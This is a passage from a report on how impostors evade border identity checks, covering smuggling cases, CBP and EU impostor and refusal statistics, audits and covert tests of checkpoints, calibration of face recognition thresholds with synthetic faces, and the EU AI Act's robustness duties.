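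Other clients risk infection and poor results, and some end up in debt to the smugglers. Khan spent six months posing as a refugee before a smuggler trusted her, and he then pressed her to accept £58,000 for two journeys, or £29,000 each. Few clients could afford a second attempt at that price. People who have agreed to an illegal journey are also in a weak position to complain about a bad operation, so they may never report even serious injuries to the authorities.

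### Why most of the targets were people

Human judgement was the main obstacle in most of these cases. Officers or airline staff had to accept the forged British passport, the friend's passport, the silicone mask and the bandages, and probably the lookalikes in the Chelmsford case. A passport office first had to accept the activists' morph and the Slovenian ones. Travellers may then have passed through automated gates with some of the Slovenian passports, but the published accounts do not record this. Only the Japanese and Emirati cases clearly involved an attempt to defeat a machine.

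Those two were also the clearest examples of concealment, whereas most of the others involved impersonation. This is probably not a coincidence. No officer can remember the faces of thousands of deported people, so someone who returns under a new name mainly has to worry about the database. An impostor only has to resemble one photograph, and at many checks a person still makes the comparison.

The age of the cases also matters, because most date from between 2009 and 2021, before the EU introduced its Entry/Exit System, and evaders could attack only the checks that existed. More of them will probably face automated checks in future. In the Romanian case described earlier, biometric checks linked one traveller to two identities, an early example of a machine exposing a deception that officers might have missed. News coverage is also biased, because silicone masks are more newsworthy than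 borrowed passports.

None of these evaders is known to have used a pattern computed to mislead a face recognition model. Ordinary morphing software blends two faces without measuring how a particular recognition model responds. Someone may have tried an adversarial pattern without being detected. If computed make-up hid a wanted person from a watchlist camera, the system would raise no alarm, and an officer who stopped him for another reason would see only make-up. But a smuggler who can get a client onto a plane with a borrowed passport has little reason to develop anything so complicated.

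## Counts, audits and covert tests of systems in use

Border agencies regularly announce how many impostors their systems have caught. These totals cover far more travellers than individual cases do, but they also leave out the impostors who get through. Auditors can check whether officers follow the rules, and covert testers can measure how often a deception works, although most of their results are secret.

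### American totals

On 5 October 2026 CBP announced that it had used face comparison on more than a billion travellers, and that the technology had detected more than 2,300 attempts to pose as someone else since 2018, according to Infobae's *Más de 1.000 millones de viajeros ya fueron verificados con reconocimiento facial* (2026). In September 2021 the count was 900 impostors among nearly 100 million travellers, according to Biometric Update's *CBP biometrics for border entry expand in Texas as imposter apprehended*. Federal News Network and GovCIO Media's *CBP's Digital Identity Plan Hones In on Advanced Biometrics Tech* give two totals from the years between. The last column of the table divides the increase in impostors since the previous announcement by the increase in travellers.

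| Announcement | Travellers compared | Impostors caught | New impostors per million new travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 100 million | 900 | 9.0 |
| Federal News Network | 223 million | 1,600 | 5.7 |
| GovCIO Media | 585 million | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| October 2026 | 1,000 million | 2,300 | 0.7 |

A fall of more than 90 percent is too large to be explained by CBP's rounding of its totals. The software may have become worse at catching impostors, fewer impostors may have tried to cross, or CBP may have extended the checks to travellers among whom impostors are rare. Some evidence supports the last explanation. Gilmer reports in *Facial Scans Catch ‘Impostors’ at Border as Agencies Embrace Use* that the "vast majority" of the first 1,000 or so impostors were caught along the Mexican border in a single year, as cameras reached the pedestrian crossings there.

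Far fewer impostors turn up at airports. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general counted 39 among 51.1 million arriving passengers, or 0.8 per million, in *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022). That is close to the latest rate in the table, so a growing share of air passengers could account for the whole fall in the rate. CBP's announcements do not break the totals down by type of crossing, so outsiders cannot check this.

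### European totals

The EU's Entry/Exit System recorded about 80,000 refusals of entry in its first year, to 12 October 2026. About 2,000 of the people refused were considered a threat to internal security, according to ABC Color's *El sistema de control de fronteras de la UE deniega 80.000 entradas* (2026). *AB Komisyonu Üyesi Brunner, EES'teki aksaklıklardan üye ülkeleri sorumlu tuttu* reports that the system logged nearly 230 million entries and exits. In it, the EU's migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, cites the refusals as proof that the system works.

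Few of the refusals involve deception. eu-LISA's *EES Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026) breaks down 19,985 refusals from January to March by reason. In 7,202 cases the traveller had not justified the purpose of the visit, and in 4,353 the traveller had already used up the permitted stay. False travel documents account for 142 refusals and false visas or residence permits for 58, together 1 percent of the total. Officers refused people on most of these grounds long before the system existed, so the total doesn't show how many people the new technology stopped. The official list of reasons also has no separate entry for a traveller who presents someone else's genuine passport.

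The European Commission has occasionally given a figure for identity fraud. In December 2025 it reported about 100 cases among more than 13.3 million crossings, 60 percent of which were recorded with biometric data, according to European Newsroom. If all the cases came from the crossings with biometric data, the rate was about 12 per million, five times CBP's average since 2018. But the two figures probably measure different things. CBP counts people who do not match the identity they claim, while the European system can also link a traveller to an earlier record under another name.

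Definitions vary within Europe too. Romanian border police found six cases of identity fraud in the first year, according to Prompt Media's *Un an de la operaționalizarea Sistemului de Intrare/Ieșire (EES)* (2026). In all six, the person was under a European arrest warrant or an entry ban in their real name. Belgium recorded 108 biometric matches in three months, and 61 percent of them linked one person to different names, according to Voice of Vienna's *Biometric Checks Block Thousands at Europe’s Borders*, which relies on an Austrian newspaper. Some of those roughly 66 people may have married or had their names spelled differently in a new passport.

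Coverage is also incomplete. Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, reports that authorities sometimes have to switch the system off when it is overwhelmed, and passengers then cross without giving biometric data. Recorded identity-fraud cases could therefore fall just because officers collected fewer fingerprints and photographs.

### The missing denominator

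As with the counts of morphs described earlier, the same number of arrests can result from very different catch rates. The table shows two invented situations in which an agency arrests 100 impostors in a year.

| | High detection | Low detection |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors who try | 111 | 1,000 |
| Impostors caught | 100 | 100 |
| Impostors who get through | 11 | 900 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |

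At these two catch rates, CBP's 2,300 impostors would mean that about 260 others got through, or about 20,700.

Changes in the count are no easier to interpret, as with the drug seizures in the earlier port example. A real improvement may barely raise it. In the high-detection case, a perfect gate would raise arrests only from 100 to 111, and if it scared impostors away, arrests would fall.

An agency could look for missed impostors by thoroughly rechecking a random sample of the travellers it has let through, but impostors are too rare for this to work quickly. If 10 million people crossed in the year, 10,000 rechecks would find about one impostor in the low-detection case and most likely none in the other.

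Covert tests need far fewer attempts, because the agency knows how many testers it sent. If officers catch 30 of 60 testers, the catch rate is about 50 percent. If they also arrest 100 real impostors, about 200 probably tried. With 60 tests, the true catch rate could be from 37 to 63 percent, so the number of real attempts could be from about 160 to 270. This range is much narrower than the one in the table, but it holds only if the testers are about as convincing as real impostors.

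### What auditors have checked

The DHS inspector general's 2022 audit examined whether officers followed procedure when a face did not match. It covered the records of all 51.1 million passengers, who arrived between May 2019 and September 2021. When the gallery search finds no match, the software compares the traveller with the photograph in their document. If that fails too, the officer must send the traveller to secondary inspection, a longer identity check away from the main queue. Officers referred about 23,000 people, and the inspector general concluded that the officers had complied with the rules.

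The audit did not measure how many impostors got through. DHS OIG acknowledges that the analysis leaves out people with fraudulent documents whom the software accepted, and people whom officers wrongly cleared after the software flagged them. Full compliance therefore does not show what share of impostors were caught. The audit also repeats CBP's claim that face comparison detects impostors dramatically better than people do, but gives no comparison to support it.

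About one referral in 590 led to a known impostor, so an officer in secondary inspection meets hundreds of honest travellers for each impostor. In the experiments described earlier, people missed more mismatched faces when mismatches were rare.

The count of 39 impostors probably depends partly on when CBP installed the equipment or changed how it handled and recorded mismatches. The earliest case dates from 26 September 2020, almost 17 months into the period, and it is unlikely that no impostor tried before then. At least 12 of the 39 were US citizens, whom officers then admitted. Six of the 39 had criminal records, and five of those six were US citizens. These five had a right to enter under their own names, so some may have borrowed a passport to hide their records, which would combine impersonation with concealment.

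GAO had examined departures two years earlier in *Facial Recognition* (2020). In a 2019 test, CBP's system exceeded its accuracy goals but missed its goal of photographing 97 percent of travellers, because airlines did not consistently photograph everyone. The accuracy figures do not cover travellers who were not photographed. GAO also found that officials received no alert when performance fell below the minimum. It recommended a plan to capture more photographs, a way to alert officials, and better privacy notices. In 2022 it told Congress that CBP had carried out some but not all of its recommendations. The inspector general could not examine departures because the exit programme kept no data on mismatches.

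The UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines how Border Force runs its passport gates. In a report that the Home Office published in February 2024, the inspector found that officers had sometimes left their posts at the gates unstaffed. An officer might notice things that a gate's camera misses. Such inspections cover staffing and procedure, but do not estimate how many impostors pass.

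### Covert tests

From November 2018 to August 2019, CBP's own covert testers posed as impostors at checkpoints that used face comparison. According to DHS OIG, officers mostly followed the procedures but did not always identify the testers. Its public report gives no catch rate. In response to the tests, CBP told officers to compare travellers with their documents whenever the gallery search failed, and to get a supervisor's approval before releasing anyone whose face did not match. It later changed the software so that officers could no longer override most mismatches themselves.

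The best-known covert tests took place at American airport security checkpoints, where screeners look for weapons and explosives rather than false identities. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of about 96 percent. If the 70 attempts were typical, the true catch rate was between about 1 and 12 percent, so chance alone cannot explain the poor result. However, the methods are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers behaved like ordinary smugglers or used inside knowledge of the equipment.

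In the public summary of another round of tests in 2017, the inspector general said only that testers had found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures. ABC News, citing an unnamed source, reported a failure rate of about 80 percent. That would be an improvement on 2015 if the tests were equally hard, but no public information shows that they were.

In 2015, the TSA set up a process to deal with weaknesses its covert tests had exposed. By September 2018, it had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses staff had entered into the process, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019).

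Agencies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Smugglers could use a named airport's failure rate to choose a route, or copy a successful method from its description. An overall failure rate would help them much less. A large smuggling group can estimate its own losses by counting the couriers who don't arrive, so the people most likely to exploit that rate may already have a better estimate. Publishing it could still encourage people who would otherwise not have tried.

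Secrecy also protects agencies from embarrassment. Without the 2015 leak, the public could not have known that the checkpoints had failed almost every test. An agency could reduce the risk by publishing results for broad types of attack after a year or two, omitting places and methods, and giving the full report to a parliamentary committee. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security already do something similar when they publish error rates but withhold some attack types or vendors' names.

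### Thresholds set with artificial faces

A covert test measures a checkpoint as configured that day, including its threshold. The agency may not know what false match rate that threshold produces. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) notes that EU rules require the Entry/Exit System's central matching service to reject fewer than 1 percent of honest travellers at a false match rate of 0.05 percent. But the rules don't specify how member states should set the thresholds on their own equipment, which compares each traveller with their passport before an officer enrols them.

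To set a threshold for an FMR of 0.1 percent, a developer compares many photographs of different people and finds the score that only one pair in 1,000 exceeds. Privacy law limits the use of real travellers' photographs for this, so computer-generated faces are an attractive substitute. Apila tested the idea with a small face recognition model designed for devices with limited computing power. Apila set thresholds using two collections of artificial faces, FLUXSyn-ID and Syn-Multi-PIE, with 100 million pairs of different people from each, and then using the two combined.

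The table shows how these thresholds, all meant to give an FMR of 0.1 percent, performed on real photographs. The second and third columns of results come from good frontal portraits of 994 people. The last column gives the share of 2,175 morphs that matched both people in them.

| Threshold set with | Threshold | Actual FMR | FNMR | Morphs that matched both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.492 | 0.0007% | 0% | 73.4% |
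| Both collections | 0.567 | 0.0003% | 0% | 41.6% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.640 | 0.0002% | 0.3% | 13.6% |

The actual false match rate was between about 140 and 500 times lower than intended. These rates are rough, since the lowest is based on only about seven false matches, but all three thresholds were clearly much stricter than intended. On good portraits, they still rejected few genuine pairs. On everyday photographs with varied light and expressions, the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold rejected 28 percent of genuine pairs and the combined one 14 percent. Apila expects conditions at a border to fall between those of the two kinds of photograph.

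A threshold set on artificial faces can also be too loose. When the FLUXSyn-ID threshold was applied to the other collection of artificial faces, the FMR was 2.39 percent, 24 times the intended rate of 0.1 percent. For an intended rate of 0.01 percent, the FMR was 57 times the target. Border gates check real faces, so this does not show that a real gate would be as loose, but it does show that developers cannot assume an artificial collection will err on the safe side.

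The results on real faces mostly point against Apila's conclusion that such errors make systems more vulnerable to morphs. The thresholds were too strict, so they let in fewer morphs than correct ones would have. A threshold with a true FMR of 0.1 percent on the portraits would have been below 0.492, so at least 73 percent of the morphs would have matched both people. This fits Ferrara and Franco's finding that, at the same FMR, commercial programs matched about 93 percent of automatically made morphs to both people. The danger is that the agency may later notice its gates are rejecting too many honest travellers and lower the threshold without measuring how many more morphs will pass.

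The experiment used one small model and no border cameras, so its exact figures will not apply to a working gate, but the advice is still sound. Apila recommends artificial faces for preliminary work and real, representative photographs for the final setting, along with a safety margin and a test on morphs. If the law allows, an agency can check its FMR without impostors by comparing each traveller's live photograph with other travellers' passport photographs. A thousand travellers give almost a million comparisons, which should contain about 500 false matches at an FMR of 0.05 percent. These pairs are random, so the agency would still have to test deliberately chosen lookalikes separately.

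### Testing a whole checkpoint

Agencies usually specify and test how well a system handles travellers who cooperate. For example, CBP plans to buy walk-through camera lanes for 38 airport terminals. According to Biometric Update's *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*, the lanes must photograph at least 99 percent of passengers, take acceptable pictures of 98 percent, leave no more than 5 percent without a match and work 99 percent of the time. A lane could meet all four targets even if it never detected a mask. CBP does the matching itself, so the contractor is not responsible for telling lookalikes apart.

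The Department of Homeland Security's recent trial of cameras for people leaving on foot is a useful model for a broader test. Kimery reports that the department invited six companies to demonstrate their technology and chose three systems. It built a replica of the crossing at its test centre, where the companies could adjust their equipment, and moved the systems to the real crossing in May 2026. The trial was about photographing people as they walked. A robustness test could use the same two stages. Testers could start at a replica, where they can fail repeatedly without disrupting traffic, and then make covert attempts at a working checkpoint.

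The covert stage should use the software version, threshold and staffing of an ordinary day. Otherwise a supplier could pass with a strict threshold that the agency later loosens to shorten the queues. The staff must not know about the test, and attempts must be rare enough that staff do not come to expect impostors. At an airport with 10,000 arrivals a day, ten attempts a day would mean that one traveller in 1,000 was a tester, and 300 attempts would take a month.

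Testers have to be good impostors, because a smuggler can choose the best match from hundreds of passports and coach his client. A tester who borrows a colleague's passport measures only how well the checkpoint stops careless people. The agency should set limits on the testers' money, time, practice attempts and inside knowledge. The test report should state those limits, how many passports the testers chose from and how they prepared. If 5 percent of attempts succeed at the start and 40 percent succeed after the testers have learned from their failures, the agency needs both figures, because the first applies to a one-off traveller and the second to an organised group.

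An overall catch rate can hide a weakness to one type of attack, so the agency should report each type separately, which takes many attempts. If it splits 300 attempts evenly among five types and six of the 60 for one type get through, the true success rate for that type could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent. The agency should also record how far each attempt got. If a gate refers 60 of 100 impostors to officers, who catch 45 and release 15, the checkpoint catches 45 percent. Better interviews could raise that by at most 15 points, while a gate that referred all 100 would raise it by 30 if officers still caught three-quarters of the impostors they saw.

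A checkpoint can reach a high catch rate by stopping many honest people, so the agency also has to publish the false alarm rate, both overall and for each group of travellers. If a gate wrongly refers 100 of 10,000 honest travellers, its overall false alarm rate is 1 percent. If 50 of those 100 belong to a group of 1,000 people, that group's rate is 5 percent and everyone else's is about 0.6 percent, a ninefold difference that the overall rate does not show. The impostors used in covert tests should also come from different groups.

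### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, which include some border systems, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change their results. Where appropriate, protective measures must cover poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err, such as adversarial examples. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must limit feedback loops, in which biased results become future training data. This can happen when a cargo model learns only from the inspections it selected.

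Article 15 sets no minimum catch rate and does not require covert tests. Because "appropriate" can be read in many ways, a developer might try to meet the duty with component tests alone.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which at borders include lie detectors and similar tools, systems that assess the risk posed by a person who wants to enter, systems that help officials decide on visa and asylum applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people. A watchlist search therefore falls under the Act's high-risk rules, as would a successor to iBorderCtrl.

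It is less clear whether Article 15 covers ordinary passport gates. The annex's border entry excludes the verification of travel documents, and its biometrics entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who he claims to be. A gate that only compares a traveller with the passport he presents could therefore fall outside Article 15, although it is an obvious target for impostors with borrowed passports and for people who share a passport with a morphed photo. The border entry concerns people and does not include models that rank cargo.

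The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including those at borders, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, and the deadline for existing AI components of the EU's large border databases, such as the Entry/Exit System, is the end of 2030.

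The Act also requires developers and authorities to register high-risk systems in an EU database, but only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the entries for migration and border control. Regulators will be able to ask how a system was tested, but researchers and travellers will still depend on what agencies choose to publish.
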